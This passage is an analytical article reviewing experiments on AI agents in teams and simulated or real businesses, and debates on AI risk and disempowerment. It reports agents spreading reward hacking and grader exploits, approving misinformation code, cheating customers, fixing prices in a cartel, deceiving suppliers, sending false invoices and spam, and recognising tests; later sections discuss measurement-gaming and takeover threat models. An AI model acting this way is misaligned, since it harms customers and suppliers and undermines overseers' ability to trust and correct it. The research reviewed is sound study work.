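The other reason is that agents who objected had little influence. Their colleagues ignored their emails and then left them out of later ones. If an agent refused to take part, the others finished the proposal without it. In one run of the news task, a programmer devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the code without mentioning that the two conflicted. Reviewers generally only ran the existing tests. None of these agents had anything to gain personally, so this failure came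 from their interaction.

Changing the organization's structure made little difference. Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancies of three to 16 agents, with hierarchical, flat or random structures. Hierarchies did slightly worse on both business and ethics. The share of agents with instructions to ignore ethics mattered more, and simple forms of review did not close the gap.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, made a large difference in most tasks.

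| Difference between teams and single agents | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten consultancy tasks | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

With the newer model, the teams' business advantage over single agents almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, along with their ethical disadvantage. The older teams had therefore probably looked more effective largely because they were willing to propose profitable misconduct. In the news task, the newer model raised the ethics scores of both single agents and teams by 0.21. The gap between them stayed the same, but a team of new agents behaved better than a single old one.

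The gap does not hold for all AI teams. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and the smaller GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. All of these models are now old, but testing each member is still not enough for a company to assume that the team is safe. The news task shows this even for a model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent.

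### Cheating that spreads

Teams can also teach their members to break rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which was faulty and would reject correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

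The table gives results from several of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Alone, but told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team whose record showed only honest work | 4% |
| In a team whose record showed an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Shown an accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
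| Shown a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Some of the cheating did not depend on interaction between agents. In the first round of one experiment, a third of the team members cheated before seeing each other's work. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The sentence did not permit cheating, but agents could learn from it what the system would reward.

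The figures of 94 and 4 percent come from teams whose agents produced the record themselves, so the teams with cheaters may have had problems that were more tempting to cheat on. Vaid ruled this out as the main explanation by planting cheats. One planted cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 percent in one OpenAI model and from 17 to 58 percent in another.

An agent that sees a colleague's cheat may learn that cheating is allowed, or may learn how to do it. Agents copied the same code more often when the record marked it as accepted, which shows that permission matters. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, after seeing that honest code failed the test and the cheats passed. The reviewer in the last row of the table approved only one of 172 cheats, and a third of the agents who saw them still cheated. A manager who rejects a cheat but leaves it where others can read it may therefore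 still spread it.

NASA took years to get used to damaged O-rings, but these agents got used to cheating after one round. They also lost the habit faster. Agents that had seen a cheat get accepted cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Clearing an agent's memory between tasks may therefore be an easy partial remedy.

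Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Four rounds after the start, 30 percent of the other agents were cheating, or 12 percent if planted honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, agents cheated 44 percent of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2 percent of the time if they did not. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so this pattern does not hold for every problem.

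Training seems to matter a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result does not show that Anthropic has solved the problem. The experiments did not vary training, so they cannot show why some models prioritize passing a test so heavily. They do show that interaction between agents can bring out a weakness that tests of a single agent would mostly miss.

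Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also find one themselves. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. After about an hour they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader, and the method for exploiting it spread through a shared library. Within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. Some agents had been reluctant to cheat but gave in to competitive pressure.

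About 24 percent of the agents objected, according to the technology site tbreak. They checked the fake proofs, warned colleagues, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, but could not enforce anything. The information was already available inside the organization, so it needed someone with the authority to switch off the grader rather than a better-informed agent.

### Vending machines

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had twenty AI models act as agents, each running a simulated vending machine for a year, and told them to maximize profit. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes the experiments, which they conducted with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in business. Each agent started with $500 and had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. Nobody told the agents to break rules or forbade them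 to.

Many of the agents cheated their customers. They refused refunds by calling defects normal variation, or invented company policies against returns. When four agents shared a market and could email each other, some fixed prices. Three of them formed a cartel they called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which collapsed when one member found another undercutting the agreed price. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) includes a similar proposal from a study of vending agents, in which Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro to charge $3 for water.

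The refusals and the cartel both served the goal in the instructions. The owner of the vending machine had no agency problem, because the agents were doing what she had asked, at the customers' expense. If she would have objected to their methods, she had not told them so. Soltes argues from the agents' written reasoning that the misconduct was deliberate. A useful test would be to add one sentence to the instructions forbidding the misconduct and see how much remained.

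The agents' attention was also scarce, because they paid for the computing they used. In their reasoning logs, they went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often unread. Simon would have called this satisficing, but the agents saved on computing at the customers' expense. The limit on computing and the goal of profit together caused this.

Later models have improved in some respects. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported that none of the three colluded, but all deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428 on average, well ahead of the other two.

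A simulation may exaggerate such behaviour if the model detects that no real people are involved. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon's tests, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper the simulation was based on. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It traded timidly and placed only small orders, so its suspicion affected its business results as well as its ethics. Recognising a test could make a model behave either better or worse than it would in a real shop.

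### Real money

Real businesses avoid part of this difficulty. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". In 72 hours they earned nothing. When email services blocked the Qwen 3.8 agent for sending too many messages, it sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 of work it had not done. The experimenters cancelled the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Most of the agents chose to sleep for more than half of the time.

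In December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of a similar trial with stronger models and stricter rules. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The losses below come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and the revenue comes from *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

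| Model | Sales in five businesses | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra ranked first on profit because it did very little. It spent little on advertising and, as Faisal reports, read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served. This was a sensible way to score well on profit, but useless for anybody who wanted a business. Fable did sell things, such as funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but only 1.7 percent of clicks on its adverts led to purchases, compared with about 4 percent typically for businesses run by people. That looks like a lack of skill, although three days is too short to judge a new business by its profit.

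There was much less misconduct than in the Bottleneck trial. Neon twice entered a false date of birth on a form, which Fable refused to do. Clear rules and better models may each have helped, but comparing the two trials cannot separate their effects.

Limited memory was the obvious problem in a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs, which owns the shop, told it to look up the policy. People reviewed the decision and carried it out. Nobody gained from the delay, and Luna had already written down everything it needed.

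Failures caused by forgetting seem to be the easiest to fix. Anthropic's office vending business lost money in 2025 but did much better after several changes, including giving the agent software to keep track of customers. Anthropic still saw a wide gap between a capable agent and a fully robust one. According to Fortune (2026), Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson, who has an interest in saying so, thinks people could not run the business much better than the agent now does. Better records are a plausible remedy for forgetting, but they would not have stopped the agents that lied to suppliers, because those agents already had accurate information about what they had paid.

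### Do smarter agents serve people worse?

Researchers disagree about whether the loss from deceptive agents will grow or shrink as the agents become more capable. In a 2019 essay, "What Failure Looks Like", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that it may grow. Developers can train an AI system to improve anything they can measure, but much of what people want is hard to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. At first people would notice the gap between the measure and what they want, and correct the system. As systems became more capable, they would find subtler ways to raise the score, including influencing the people who would correct them. Eventually institutions would score well on every measure while people lost the ability to steer them.

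Suppose a city has 100 burglaries a month and rewards an AI system for reducing the number reported. A weak system can only improve patrols, which prevents 10 burglaries. A stronger system could prevent 20 with better patrols, or could discourage 50 victims from reporting. It discourages reporting, because that leaves 50 reports instead of 80. The city still has 100 burglaries, 10 more than under the weak system, but believes it has 50. If the city surveyed residents and penalized the system for hidden burglaries, the stronger system would prevent 20 and outperform the weak one.

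Christiano also feared that trial and error would produce systems that seek influence, because influence helps a system score well on almost any measure. These systems could behave well until a crisis gave them the chance to stop doing so.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that Christiano was describing an agency problem, which economists have studied for decades. In their models, agents earn a rent, a gain beyond what they would need to accept the job, because they know things the principal does not. But Hanson knew of no result showing that principals do much worse when their agents are smarter. An agent's rent can grow while the principal gains too. For example, the principal gets 70 if an ordinary agent produces 100 and keeps 30, but 120 if a smarter agent produces 200 and keeps 80. A principal who expected to end up with less by hiring the smarter agent would not hire him.

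Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this literature in 2020 to see which of the two it supported, and found that it rarely fits the situations in dispute. Few of its models have an agent far more capable than the principal, and small changes in their assumptions can reverse the results. The models usually assume that courts enforce the contract and that agents work because the principal pays them. Rent is also too narrow a measure of harm, because the principal can lose far more than the agent gains. The lack of a result showing that smarter agents are more dangerous is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, and it isn't evidence for Christiano's fears either.

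Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI risk, pointed to agents who depose their principals. In 751, for example, Pepin, who ran the Frankish kingdom on behalf of its king, had himself made king. In the usual models, a principal can lose only what she has put into the contract, but she can lose everything if the agent can take over. Suppose the principal in the last example already owns 500, and the smarter agent may seize it along with that year's output. Hiring him is then worse than hiring the ordinary agent if the chance of a seizure is above about 8 percent. Such cases show that the danger is possible but not that it rises with intelligence, since a capable minister may also have made the kingdom richer and safer for years.

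Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can still tell a good result from a bad one. Hanson's principal may not see what her agent does, but she understands the situation well enough to know what to expect from him and what to pay for. Christiano's public is wrong about what it is getting, like the city that believes its burglaries have halved. People who hire a surgeon cannot judge the operation either, but they can find out how earlier patients did, and other surgeons can check the work. These safeguards fail if the harm takes decades to appear or if the only competent checkers are AI systems with the same weakness.

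It also matters whether people can dismiss the agent. A company can replace a bad supplier, but a government that has let its staff go may depend on the systems that took over their work. Competition between AI systems would help as long as they do not collude. The vending cartels show that they can collude, though the September tests show that newer models do not always do so. Courts and police would have to remain independent of the agents they restrain.

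AI also changes the remedies. Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make decisions at great speed and scale, in ways people cannot interpret. A fine does little to deter a system that owns nothing. But a developer can test how a thousand copies of a model each handle a bribe and then retrain the model, while an employer cannot run such a test on an applicant. These tests are less useful if the model recognizes them, as Fable did in the vending simulation.

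The experiments so far do not support a simple version of either view. Claude Opus 4.5 produced much smaller ethical gaps than its predecessor in most tasks. If capability alone made agents worse, the gaps should have grown. But its developer had also worked on its safety, so capability was not the only thing that changed. GPT-6 Sol, the most profitable of the three models in Andon's September test, kept goods without paying for them. Christiano's argument depends most on the assumption that people will be unable to see what has gone wrong. That assumption does not hold in any of these experiments, because the researchers could read the emails, count the instances of misconduct, and publish what they found.

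### Institutions that no longer need people

"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that even agents that do exactly what they are told might leave most people worse off. It starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to offer something in return. Voting and consumer choice also constrain institutions, but they work better when voters and consumers can withhold their labour.

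A government that cares only about its revenue can still have a reason to build schools. Suppose a school programme costs 10 and makes workers productive enough to pay 15 more in tax, so the government funds it. If AI then takes over two thirds of the work, the extra tax falls to 5. The government no longer has a financial reason to fund the programme, even though its attitude to children has not changed and no AI system has disobeyed an order.

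Soldiers are a more serious example. In August 1991 Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A perfectly obedient robot army would solve the agency problem between ruler and army, but it would also remove the protection that everyone else gets from soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because a company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down will fall behind its rivals. Companies that no longer need workers can also use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue have reason to pass them. Each step may look reasonable to the people who take it, but the result could be a permanent loss of human influence. Anthropic also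 expects AI agents to run some institutions entirely, where they are faster or cheaper, but it does not conclude that people must lose control.

If every system does as it is told, however, somebody is still giving the orders. That suggests the danger is a few owners and officials holding power over everybody else, rather than humanity as a whole losing control. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that competition constrains the owners too, because an owner who puts human welfare before growth will fall behind one who does not. This answer is convincing only while there are close rivals. A monopolist, or a group of countries that had agreed on limits, could put human welfare first without falling behind.

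Capable AI could also help people see the danger and act together. An AI adviser could tell voters which laws would weaken them, and AI systems could check whether rival companies or countries were keeping an agreement. This would help if the problem is that people do not understand what is happening or cannot trust each other, but less so if those who gain from the change have better AI systems or do not want an agreement.

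Pensioners are a common counterexample. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments treat them well because they vote and own property, so people can keep influence without working. But pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and people still staff the police and courts that protect their savings. Their position is therefore weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

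Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer parallel, since their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a longer period and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. If AI is similar, the outcome may depend on the institutions a country has before the new income arrives. Citizens would then have the most power to secure a share of the income and legal limits on robot armies while their governments still need them as taxpayers and soldiers.
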